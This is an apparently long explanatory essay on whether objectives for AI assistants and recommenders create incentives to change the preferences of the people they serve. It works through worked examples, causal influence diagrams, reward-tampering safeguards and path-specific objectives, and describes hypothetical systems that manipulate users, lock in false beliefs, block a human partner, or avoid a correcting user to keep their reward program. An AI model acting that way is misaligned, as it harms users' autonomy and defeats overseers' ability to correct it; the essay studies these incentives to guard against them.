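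A theorem in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) shows how a group can become permanently confident of something false. When people and an AI system keep learning from one another's stated beliefs, they can count the same evidence repeatedly without realising it. If they trust one another enough for this loop to amplify itself, the group ends up locked into a false belief. In a group of 101, this happens if the humans and the AI each discount the other's reports by less than a factor of ten. The paper leaves open how the loop would interact with other forces that pull people out of lock-in. In both accounts, reducing trust should weaken the lock-in. It wouldn't remove the robot's incentive in the kitchen, because the robot can block the human whether or not the human trusts it.

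### Which way the system pushes

The same objective changes Derek and keeps Bob a believer. The direction depends on which group of plans contains the one with the highest initial total: those under which the person still has θ₀ at the last step, or those under which they have lost it. The total includes any reward lost in bringing about or preventing the change. The system has a reason to keep the person at θ₀ if that produces more of what θ₀ values, and to let θ₀ go if losing it produces more. Whether the system has to influence the person depends on what they would have done without it.

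| | Someone who keeps θ₀ ends up with more of what θ₀ values | Someone who has lost θ₀ ends up with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the system, the person keeps θ₀ | The system leaves them as they are (Bob in his natural state) | Influence away from θ₀ (Derek, Charlie, the clickbait reader) |
| Without the system, the person loses θ₀ | Reward lock-in (Bob as a believer, the Overcooked player) | The system lets them change, or speeds the change up |

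A reader's state at the last step can be a poor summary of their state along the way. The clickbait feed could show clickbait for eight steps, win the reader back with one news story and finish with clickbait, for a total of 29. The reader would be trusting at the last step but disillusioned for most of the time before it. Clickbait throughout is worth only one point more, so a slight change in the scores would make the plan with the news story the best one. The reader would then be classed as trusting at the end, although the experience would not be much better.

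Small changes in the world can also reverse the direction in which the robot steers the human. Suppose the Overcooked pair would finish ten dishes whichever job the human did. Under the initial reward function, a human who stays with plates brings in 10 × 26 = 260 points and one who switches to onions brings in 10 × 25 = 250, so the robot blocks the onion. But if the pair could finish eleven dishes with the human on onions, switching would be worth 11 × 25 = 275. If the human was about to pick up an onion anyway, the robot would only have to get out of the way, but if they would never have tried it, the robot would have a reason to block the plates until they did.

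## Side effect or incentive: what the system is optimising for

Someone who trusts the initial reward objective could reply to these examples that Derek's change of heart is a side effect, because his assistant gains nothing from his unhappiness. A delivery van similarly wears down the road, but its driver has no incentive to damage it. If this is right, Carroll and colleagues have shown only that the objective has side effects, as most objectives do. A system that scores everything by θ₀ would still have no incentive to change what the person later wants.

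This answer depends on what counts as an incentive. Much of the earlier research on AI incentives uses the word roughly as this defender does, and defines it precisely enough to apply to Derek and Charlie.

### Decisions, causes and rewards in a diagram

The definition comes from *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and four co-authors. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which show a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. A square is a decision by the system, a diamond is a quantity it tries to maximise, and a circle is any other relevant variable. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the first node may affect the second. An arrow into a square means that the system knows the first node's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

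In a diagram of a news feed rewarded for clicks, the square is the choice of posts, the diamond is the number of clicks, and a circle is the user's opinions. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because some posts attract more clicks than others. Another path runs from the posts to the opinions and then to the clicks, because posts can change people's opinions and people click on posts they agree with.

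To find out whether the feed has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions, take its best decision and work out the expected total reward, U. Then work it out again with one alteration. The feed makes the same decision, but the opinions turn out as they would have under some other decision, a. In general, if X is the thing in question and X(a) is the value it would have had under a, there is an instrumental control incentive over X when, for every best policy, some a gives

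E[U with X set to X(a)] ≠ E[U].

*Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. The forum post *incentives from a causal perspective* describes the variables with such an incentive as the ones a system is both able and willing to control. In its example, Mr Jones would like to control the weather for the sake of his grass, but nothing he decides affects the weather, so he has no such incentive over it.

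A diagram can show that a system lacks an instrumental goal but not that it has one, as Everitt and colleagues point out in their paper on reward tampering, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Showing that a system has such a goal also requires numerical values for the relationships in the diagram.

*Agent Incentives* also suggests a remedy for the news feed. The designer learns a model of the user's opinions in advance, freezes it, and rewards the feed for the clicks the frozen model predicts. The feed can still change the user's opinions, but it has no incentive to, because the changed opinions no longer affect its reward. This is a simple version of the initial reward objective, and it works when the feed's reward depends only on the posts and the frozen model.

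### A guarantee for reward programs

Everitt and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of diagram to study the program that computes a machine's reward. Their safeguard against tampering with this program is called current-reward-function optimisation. If ρₜ is the reward program at step t, a system with the safeguard plans at step k by maximising Σ R(sₜ; ρₖ), whereas an ordinary system maximises Σ R(sₜ; ρₜ).

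Because k advances, the system can undo its own work. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then push them out again because someone has changed its program to reward diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of the safeguard. One takes into account that its future actions will follow its future program, while the other plans as if its present program will govern everything it does.

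The versions are compared in a small grid world, where a robot should collect diamonds but its program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The robot can also step on tiles that switch the settings.

| System | Best behaviour in the grid world |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Switches the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collects both |
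| Safeguard, aware of future changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Safeguard, ignoring future changes | Neither avoids the user nor switches the settings, and collects diamonds |

The robot that anticipates changes to its reward program avoids the user because a correction would make it stop pursuing the rocks. Everitt and colleagues prove that the only instrumental goal such a system can have for its reward program is to preserve it. For the version that ignores future changes, they prove the stronger result that it has no instrumental goal to influence the program at all.

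Both results assume that the reward program is private, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, and that it scores states of the world, not its own later settings. The result for the aware version also assumes that the program carries no information about how the world will develop. Everitt and colleagues say that these assumptions would be easy to miss, and they give an example in which the program isn't private. If others can inspect the program, the system may have an incentive to rewrite it to convince them that the system will cooperate.

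### Derek's diagram and Charlie's

The definition in *Agent Incentives* covers a single decision, so the square in Derek's diagram stands for the assistant's whole ten-year plan. An arrow leads from the plan to a circle for the life Derek leads. One arrow from that circle leads to the diamond, where his initial reward function scores that life, and another leads to a circle for his preferences, because living as a poet makes him unhappy. No arrow leaves the preferences circle. Derek's unhappiness doesn't make him write less or give up, so it affects nothing that his initial reward function scores. If he led the same life but stayed ambitious, as he would have under inaction, the total would still be 90. The assistant therefore has no instrumental control incentive over his preferences, and on this definition the defender is right about Derek.

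In Charlie's diagram, the only path from the plan to the reward runs through his target and then the amount he drinks. The best plan earns a total reward of −1 over ten steps. If the assistant frightened him in the same way but his target stayed at two, the total would be −10. Because these totals differ, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over his preferences.

So the defence fails for Charlie even on its own definition of incentive. Carroll and colleagues don't make this argument. They grant that the initial objective removes "direct" incentives to influence the person, and rely on a broader definition of incentive. But the chain follows from their description of Charlie, so they seem to concede too much.

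People act on their preferences, so those preferences are not private in the way that a reward program that sits in a computer and returns numbers may be. The defence treats the two as alike.

The same test sorts the other examples from the last section.

| Example | Total under the best plan | Same plan, with preferences as they would have been under inaction | Instrumental control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
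| Derek | 90 | 90 | No |
| Charlie | −1 | −10 | Yes |
| Clickbait reader | 30 | 30 | No |
| Bob, already a believer | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Overcooked player, ten dishes | 260 | 250 | Yes |

The defender could still say that Charlie's misery is a side effect, and this seems fair. His θ covers both what he aims for and how he judges what he gets, and the assistant needs only the first. If the diagram had a separate circle for each, the target would lie on the path to the reward and the dissatisfaction would not. Whether a change counts as a side effect therefore depends partly on how finely someone draws the diagram. But Charlie's target is part of what he wants, so the original claim that the system has no incentive to change what people want still fails.

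An instrumental control incentive can also exist when the change lowers the system's reward. Suppose unhappy Derek wrote so little that his initial reward function gave each year as a poet only 5. Always encouraging him would still be the best plan, with a total of 45, but the total would be 90 if he stayed ambitious. Because these totals differ, the assistant would have an instrumental control incentive over Derek's preferences. It would have a reason to keep him ambitious if it could.

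The distinction also affects how the assistant responds when someone else steps in. If a friend taught Derek to enjoy being a poet, his assistant would lose nothing, so it would have no reason to interfere. If a doctor persuaded Charlie that he needn't aim for more than two units, his assistant would lose a point for every day he returned to drinking one, so it would have a reason to frighten him again. However, Derek's assistant would resist a friend who tried to get him to give up poetry altogether, even though that friend's help may be what he most needs.

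### Counting side effects on purpose

Carroll and colleagues respond to cases like Derek's by saying that their definition deliberately includes side effects. Their example is an objective that rewards a policy only for being random. The best policy is then the most random one, regardless of how it affects people.

A music player with this objective would play every kind of music equally often. A listener who would otherwise have played the same few jazz albums all year might develop a taste for sea shanties. The new taste doesn't help the player meet its objective, so the player has no instrumental control incentive over it. But if every optimal policy has this effect, Carroll and colleagues say the objective creates an incentive for influence, because successful optimisation will also change the listener.

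This broader use of "incentive" is slightly strange, but it is as deliberate as the narrower one. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) argue that an earlier definition overstated the incentives that shape a system's policy, and they try to identify the ones that do. To some extent, then, the two sides are answering different questions. Those who use the word narrowly ask whether the system uses the change in the person to earn its reward, while those who use it broadly ask whether the person will change if the system does its job well.

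For someone deciding whether to give Derek the assistant, the second question seems more important. The defender's comparison with the delivery van also supports Carroll and colleagues. Crashes become rarer as the driver improves, but wear on the road increases with the number of deliveries, and Derek's unhappiness is like the wear. If encouragement works half the time, he can expect 4.5 unhappy years out of ten. An assistant that learns to succeed every time doubles its reward and also doubles his unhappy years to nine.

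Carroll and colleagues add that work on removing direct incentives assumes that side effects are usually less harmful than deliberate influence. Whether this holds depends on the person and the setting, but it is somewhat plausible, since a system that searches for ways to change someone will probably do so more effectively than one that changes them by chance.

### Taking the incentive out

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove the direct incentive and examines when this is enough. It calls part of a system's environment delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs may be delicate, because it might be unethical for a designer to rank them at all. An asset's price may be too, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal market manipulation.

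Their method compares each possible action with a default action. The designer estimates how the delicate part would develop under the default. The system then chooses the action that would earn the most reward if the delicate part developed as estimated and everything else responded to the action. This removes every causal path from the decision to the reward that runs through the delicate part, so the system has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate part.

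They demonstrate the method with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the robot can clear it only by pushing them into the river. An ordinary robot pushes the person and collects 10. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and calculates the reward as if they were still on the path, pushing gains the robot nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way, so it can still adapt to the change without having an incentive to cause it.

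Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss Derek or Charlie, but their method can be applied to both. Charlie would have kept aiming for two units if the assistant had done nothing, so the calculation assumes that target whatever the assistant does. Frightening him is then worth −10 over ten steps, the same as doing nothing. Putting the full jug on his desk is still worth −1, so the assistant chooses the jug. Scoring everything by his initial reward function would not have been enough to produce this choice, because the calculation would still have used his real, raised target to predict how much he drinks.

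The method changes nothing for Derek. He would have stayed ambitious if the assistant had not acted, so the calculation is for an ambitious Derek living as a poet for nine years. The total is 90, and the assistant encourages him.

The calculation is also difficult to carry out. For Charlie, it needs the amount he would drink after the assistant frightened him if his target were still what it would have been without the fright. No experiment can put him in both situations at once. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify these effects, although a simulation can if it makes further assumptions. They suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate part would naturally develop:

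- predict what would happen under a trusted default policy;
- assume a rule for how it usually changes;
- hold it at its present value.

They regard the frozen preference model and current-reward-function optimisation as versions of the third.

Removing the incentive to change the delicate part makes a system safe only if that part is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as robust to actions that don't aim to change it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already meet influences from many directions, but they say that stability depends on circumstances, is an empirical question and comes in degrees. One ordinary behaviour that harms something is enough to show that it is unstable, but it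 is much harder to prove that none will.

Their main experiment shows what happens without stability, using a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the system shows articles to a sample of users and earns a reward of 1 for every click. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often in later samples. Users also become more interested in whatever type of article they see, whether or not they click. Training lasts 2,000 steps, and every ten steps copies of the most successful systems replace the least successful. Without a safeguard, this selection favours systems that attract predictable users and make them even more predictable.

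Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence loyalty, since a recommender can earn loyalty by giving good recommendations. They used their method to calculate the scores for selection, and tried all three ways of estimating how preferences would naturally develop. They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds and measured how far users' preferences moved from their starting point. All three versions reduced this drift, and the trusted default policy (here, random recommendations) reduced it slightly more than the other two. The recommendations were about as accurate as before, loyalty changed at much the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

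But the preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, so it changes their preferences faster, whether or not it has an incentive to. The simulation assumes this tendency, so it is weak evidence of how stable real people's tastes are. But it does show that removing a recommender's incentive to change preferences does not by itself protect them.

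Farquhar and colleagues also describe a user for whom the most interesting content, by the standards of their present world-view, happens to be radicalising. This is very close to Derek's situation. They call such effects "incentivized side-effects", drawing on Armstrong and Gorman's earlier criticism of the narrower definition. *Counterfactual control incentives* is the source of that criticism. If a delicate variable and the reward carry information about each other, a system may influence the variable systematically without any incentive to control it. In Derek's case, one can tell whether the assistant earned its 10 points in a given year by asking whether he was unhappy.

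### Treating preferences as a fixed fact

So far we have assumed that the system knows θ₀ from the start. A real system has to learn it, which creates another opportunity for influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while acting on it. Such a system may steer the learning towards a function that is easier to satisfy, or avoid learning altogether. It may also choose an action that is worse than some alternative under every reward function it is considering.

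Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a good learning process should have. An unriggable process prevents the system from steering the result towards a reward function that is easier to optimise. An uninfluenceable process works by learning facts about the environment. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that its user wants a garden or a workshop, so it tosses a coin and treats the outcome as the user's answer. This process is unriggable because each option still has a 50% chance, but it isn't uninfluenceable because the assistant hasn't learnt anything about the user. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

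Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. The system can treat the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Or it can work out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximise that. Under assumptions like the earlier ones, neither system has an incentive to distort what the user tells it. Both may still have an incentive to seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues mention that a system might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

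The initial reward objective with a known θ₀ is a limiting case of the first approach, because the reward function is a fact about the past that the system already knows. Derek's assistant therefore fully meets the standard of uninfluenceability. But that standard protects only the system's estimate of what Derek wanted at the start, and doesn't stop the system from changing what he will want next year.

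*Heroin model*, a forum post by Stuart Armstrong, describes another way a supposedly fixed reward function can go wrong. In its example, an AI system can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person will desperately seek more heroin if the system forces it on them, but will make moderate efforts to avoid it otherwise. The system treats the person's preferences as an unchangeable historical fact and assumes the person always acts rationally on them.

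At first, the system knows little about people except that they probably think heroin is bad, so it leaves the person alone. Then it learns exactly how they would behave if forced to take heroin and if left alone. If the person is rational, only one of the reward functions it is considering fits both behaviours. Under that function, they strongly prefer heroin if someone forces it on them and mildly prefer to avoid it otherwise. If satisfying a strong preference is worth 2 and a mild one 1, forcing heroin on the person earns more reward than leaving them alone, so the system does it. More data can't correct the mistake, because a complicated enough set of preferences can make any behaviour look rational.

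In the comments, one reader objects that the person's behaviour doesn't determine what the system will do. The person never chooses whether the system forces heroin on them, so subtracting 1,000 from every score in the heroin branch would leave their behaviour the same. But forcing heroin would then earn −998, so the system would leave them alone. The reader suggests checking whether the person tries to bring about or prevent the event that separates the two branches. If they do neither, the system should treat the branches as equally good.

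Armstrong and the reader also disagree about whether the system makes the person's preferences "easier to satisfy", in the post's words. Armstrong thinks it does, because a single craving replaces difficult wishes about things like art and meaning. The reader replies that addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the system can supply. The reader also asks why desperately seeking heroin should be evidence that having it is wonderful, when it could equally be evidence that going without is terrible. Armstrong accepts this as a good point.

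The objection about the 1,000 points seems right, so the model doesn't predict that such a system would force heroin on people. But the system's choice depends on assumptions that we can't check by observing the person's behaviour, and under some of those assumptions it would force heroin on the person. Using a fixed reward function doesn't prevent this if the function already covers what the person will want after the system has changed them.

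Derek's case doesn't have this gap. Ambitious Derek's reward function scores being a poet and not being one on a single scale, so subtracting the same number from both scores wouldn't change which is higher. He will also say that he wants to be a poet if someone asks him before the assistant does anything.

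## Whether a better initial reward would remove the problem

Derek's answer could still mislead the assistant, because people often ask for things they turn out not to want. A critic could therefore accept every calculation so far but object to the +10, arguing that the designer learned the wrong reward function and that an assistant that maximised the right one would have left Derek alone.

Carroll and colleagues' reward functions come from a learning method and include its mistakes, so one could object that a better initial reward would remove the problem. Whether a better method would help depends on what the mistake is.

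### A means mistaken for an end

Perhaps Derek wants to be a poet only because he expects it to make him happy, and the learning method has recorded poetry as the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and is thinking of her health. Her assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case but look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

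They use a three-state model to show how much damage this confusion can do. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal (the means) has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal (the end) has a large reward, M. At each step the system can stay where it is or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability, ε. From the instrumental goal, a move leads straight to the terminal goal, and from there the system returns to the common state.

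Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. That is about 0.97 per step, the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, which the system gets by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

The value of a state, unlike its reward, includes the rewards that will follow. The instrumental goal has a poor reward but a high value, because the 100 points are one step away. With these numbers, its value is about 97 higher than that of the common state. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function conflates the two if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

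(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. They prove that for any fixed minimum β, however small, a system that maximises this mixture will stay at the instrumental goal forever, provided M is large enough and ε small enough. In the example, a β of 0.03 is sufficient. If the common state scores 0, the mixture gives the instrumental goal about 1.9, so staying there earns 1.9 per step, compared with about 1.0 for completing the rounds.

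A common way of learning rewards can produce this mixture. The designer asks a person to choose between short sequences of events and assumes they prefer the one with more reward. But people also consider where each sequence leaves them. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method returns the person's value function instead of their reward function if it has unlimited data, every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states. In the three-state model with ε at 0.01, the resulting system stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.01.

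Similarly, in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, a system playing *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there. It needed the ladder to reach a key, but the learned function rewarded it for being on the way there.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment may start with a patient resisting the urge to wash their hands, first for a minute and then for longer. A reward function learned from therapists' choices would probably reward the short abstentions for their own sake. Curing the patient would end the sessions and therefore the reward, so the system might repeat the first exercise indefinitely. The effect would be much the same as reward lock-in, except that the patient never wanted to stay the same.

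Unlike in the three-state model, Derek's assistant does get him the life he asked for. But the result about learning also covers people who are wrong about what their choices will lead to. The critic is right about a man who chooses poetry because he wrongly expects to enjoy it, since the method can turn his expectation into a reward for poetry.

One proposed repair comes from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), an earlier paper by Marklund and Van Roy, which models each choice as depending on the rewards in the sequence plus the value the person assigns to its final state. Fitting both parts separates what the person wants from what they believe, even if those beliefs are wrong. An assistant with the corrected reward function could then predict for itself that poetry would make the man miserable, and leave him alone. It might still have a reason to make him easier to please, because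 that would also increase his happiness.

Any correction to the initial reward may have to be very precise, since a 3% mixture was enough to ruin the result above. But Marklund and colleagues prove this sensitivity only for their three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. They think the danger is greatest where high rewards are hard to collect often and a state with low reward but high value is easy to revisit.

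None of this helps Derek as Carroll and colleagues describe him. He wants to be a poet even if it doesn't make him happy, so poetry is already an end for him, and a method that separated means from ends perfectly would still return the +10.

### What he would want if he knew more

Derek might want poetry for its own sake and still have little idea what a life of poetry is like. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't get him what he wants. A system could instead act on Fred's informed preferences, meaning what he would want if he knew the relevant facts.

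*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a forum post co-written by crazy88, traces this idea back to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick in 1874. It also points out that someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person would already know and wouldn't want to look it up. Several philosophers therefore ask what the informed version would advise the actual person to do.

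An ideal observer, by contrast, is an impartial judge whose reactions determine what is right. Kawall regards Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) as perhaps the best-known explicit defence of the theory. According to the summary published by EPFL, Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, has no personal stake or passions, is consistent and is otherwise normal. The theory would be circular if the observer had to know moral facts too, because the observer's reactions determine what those facts are.

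Yudkowsky applies the idea of informed preferences to humankind as a whole. He proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It should then act on those wishes where they agree.

If an accurate description of a poet's life made Derek lose interest in it, the corrected reward function would score that life low, the assistant would have no reason to encourage him, and the objection would succeed again. But Derek's ambition already allows for unhappiness, so he may learn nothing from the description that matters to him.

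Yudkowsky gives two pieces of guidance that suggest different answers in such a case. He thinks that when one human helps another, the person being helped should have the last word if they have heard the argument and still disagree. A human friend would then have to respect Derek's ambition. Yudkowsky is stricter about genies. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was deadly, and granted it after Fred told it to stop talking, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting him. Derek faces nine unhappy years rather than death, so it is unclear which rule should cover his assistant.

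Yudkowsky would call Derek's wish for poetry "muddled", as when someone won't want a banana if they get one tomorrow but will complain if they don't. Derek longs for poetry when he doesn't have it and dislikes it when he does. Yudkowsky wants muddle to weaken the case for acting more than the case for holding back. A system built to his plan would therefore probably leave Derek alone because his wishes conflict, even if he had no false beliefs for it to correct.

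A description may also be a poor substitute for experience. The forum post discusses the philosopher David Sobel, who argued in 1994 that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can bias their judgement of another. Both claims seem true of Derek. A trial year as a poet would make him unhappy with poetry, and a year away from it would bring back his ambition. After either year, the designer would be asking one of the two Dereks already in the model, not the neutral, informed judge the proposal requires.

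Sobel considered an adviser who lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He objected that remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. He also pointed out that a person's outlook changes over time, so each person would have many ideal advisers, who might disagree.

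One reply, based on a suggestion by Nick Bostrom, is to simulate many versions of the person and let them vote and trade in a parliament. A commenter on crazy88's post argues that the only limit on the number of voices is how many the hardware can model. In the post, crazy88 admits that no member would have lived every life and that someone might have to choose the members carefully. In Derek's case, a parliament of one ambitious Derek and one unhappy Derek would be tied, and whoever picked the third member would decide the result.

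The post fairly points out that the proposal is meant to estimate what a person values, not to define it, so a rough version could still be useful. A rough version is good enough for the example of Fred and his boxes.

Carroll and colleagues are more pessimistic about finding a person's "true" reward function. They see two ways to try. The first is to correct the person's feedback for every bias, which requires knowing how the feedback goes wrong. They cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that this is impossible to learn in general. The second is to learn from the person's feedback in a condition where they judge perfectly, but this would require the person to be all-knowing, and nobody ever has been.

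Even if a designer somehow obtained informed Derek's reward function, maximising it could change Derek. The calculation that gave 90 used only the +10 for each step as a poet, so the result did not depend on whether the person who gave this score was ignorant. If informed Derek also gave +10, the assistant would follow the same plan.

### Scoring the change itself

Derek might have a view about becoming someone who dislikes poetry. People often have such preferences about their own preferences. Many smokers, for example, would like to stop wanting cigarettes. Yudkowsky gives a more violent case, in which Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky wouldn't count killing Steve as helping Fred.

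Carroll and colleagues' model would need extending to score such changes directly. A simple way to do it is to subtract a penalty, λ, for every step at which the person no longer has their initial preferences. The assistant would then maximise

Σ [R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − λdₜ], summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1,

where dₜ is 1 if θₜ differs from θ₀ and 0 otherwise.

With constant encouragement, Derek is an unhappy poet at nine of the ten steps. Each of those nine steps now scores 10 − λ, so the total is 9 × (10 − λ).

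| Penalty per step (λ) | Always encourage | Do nothing | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | Always encourage |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | Always encourage |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 12 | −18 | 0 | Do nothing |

The plan changes once λ is above 10, whatever the horizon. If a single penalty, P, were instead applied for leaving the initial preferences, constant encouragement would be worth 90 − P, so P would have to exceed 90 to change the plan. Over H steps, P would have to exceed 10(H − 1), so a penalty of 100 would protect Derek for ten years but not for forty. Someone asked how much they would mind changing could easily give a number without thinking about how long the change would last.

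The penalty also prevents changes that people would welcome. Suppose again that Derek comes to love being a poet and scores each step of it at +20. With λ at 12, always encouraging him is still worth −18 to the assistant, so it does nothing. Derek would have preferred the encouragement both before and after the change, since he misses out on 90 points by his original scores, without the penalty, and 180 by the scores he would have given at the time.

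A finer penalty could avoid this by subtracting 12 per step if Derek becomes unhappy and nothing if he comes to love the life. But he would then have to rate versions of himself that he has never been, and people aren't always good at this. Many teenagers would hate to become someone who enjoys gardening, for example, and some of them later enjoy it. The finer penalty therefore brings back the problem of the informed judge.

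Some people also have bad reasons for wanting to stay the same. If Bob starts out believing in conspiracy theories, ten steps of inaction already total −1,000 under his initial reward function. He would no longer hold his belief at nine of those steps, so a penalty of λ = 12 per step would lower the total to −1,000 − 9 × 12 = −1,108. The penalty would give the system even more reason to keep him a believer.

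A designer could instead penalise departures from the preferences Bob would have had under inaction. Before the last step, each exposure scores 100 and inaction scores −100, so exposure gains 200. The penalty would have to exceed 200 per step to stop the lock-in, compared with 10 for Derek. No single moderate value of λ would work for both men.

It also matters who chooses λ. If the learning method gets it from Derek, it may well be small, because he wants to be a poet even if he later stops wanting to be one. Any value below 10 doesn't change the assistant's plan. If the designer sets λ at 12 instead, the designer spares Derek nine unhappy years by overruling him. That may be the right decision, but the reason for it doesn't come from Derek's initial reward function.

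### Putting the person in the state

A critic might say that the problem comes from an incomplete description of the state. If the state included Derek's cognitive state, a single reward function could take his unhappiness into account and would not need to change.

The most obvious function of this kind produces the real-time reward objective, which gave the system a reason to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that the larger state doesn't require this choice. Each step begins with one cognitive state and ends with another, and a designer could score the step using either state or neither.

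Their theorem that an ordinary MDP can reproduce the best policies of any rule for scoring whole histories shows how far this approach can go. If U is the rule, the proof builds the MDP as follows:

- The state at step t is the full record so far: s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, sₜ, θₜ.
- Each transition adds the latest action and its results to the record.
- The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is the score that U gives to the whole record.

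Every history gets the same score in the new problem as in the old one, so the same policies are optimal in both. Some rules need less memory than this; the real-time objective, for instance, needs only the current cognitive state.

The critic is therefore right that a fixed reward function need not cause the problem. If someone can express good behaviour as a score for whole histories, a system that maximises that fixed score will behave well. The penalties above can be part of such a score, because they become ordinary rewards once the state includes θ.

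But the theorem takes U as given and doesn't help a designer choose it. Derek's case has two possible actions at each of ten steps and no chance events, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. One designer could score them all by the initial objective, which gives constant encouragement 90, and another by the real-time objective, which gives it −90. Both would have an ordinary MDP with the same states, actions and transitions, but their assistants would do opposite things.

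Carroll and colleagues argue that the structure of a problem may not determine which U to choose either. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she wants them once she has energy.

Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want Bob's system to convert him. A rule based only on the scores and transitions must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

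Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the description leaving out things that matter, such as whether the new preferences rest on false beliefs. But they think it would be very hard in practice to include everything relevant and get people to score it correctly. A fuller description would help to distinguish Bob from Diana, but someone would still have to decide how much a false belief should count against a preference.

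The critic's objection therefore works if Derek has made a mistake, either because he wanted happiness all along or because he would give up poetry if he understood a poet's life. It also works if he minds losing his ambition more than he values the years of poetry. It fails if he understands all this and still wants to be a poet. His initial reward function is then already accurate, so a designer who wants to protect him has to give weight to something other than what he wants at the start.

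## Which of the person's judgements should count

Suppose ambitious Derek's +10 is accurate. He would approve of the assistant's plan, but the man who lives as a poet from step 1 to step 9 would object. Anyone who calls the plan bad for Derek has to explain why the poet's objection should count for more than ambitious Derek's approval.

Holding Derek only to his own standards does not avoid this, because those standards favour poetry at step 0 and oppose it at step 1. Bricker argues in *Prudence* (1980) that whether a person was prudent depends on that person's own concept of the good, so an observer who calls a life prudent is making a factual claim and not evaluating the life. But he adds that people's values change throughout their lives.

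### The case for ambitious Derek

If Parfit's discussion of his lost wish to write poetry counts against ambitious Derek, it is a better argument against keeping Derek in poetry than against helping him start. Few people think that a desire someone has lost gives them a strong reason to act, but Derek still wants to be a poet when the assistant first encourages him. From step 1 he no longer does, and the assistant has to encourage him eight more times to reach the full 90 points.

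Parfit also specified that he had not come to think less of poetry. If he had, his old desire would have rested on a judgement he now rejected, which would easily explain why it no longer mattered. Unhappy Derek may not have rejected his earlier judgements either. People can dislike a life and still think it worthwhile, as many exhausted doctors do.

In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman expects to inherit land and, as a socialist, intends to give it to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He also asks her to promise that she won't agree, even if he later wants her to. When he does ask her, years later, she may well feel that only the young man he used to be could release her from the promise.

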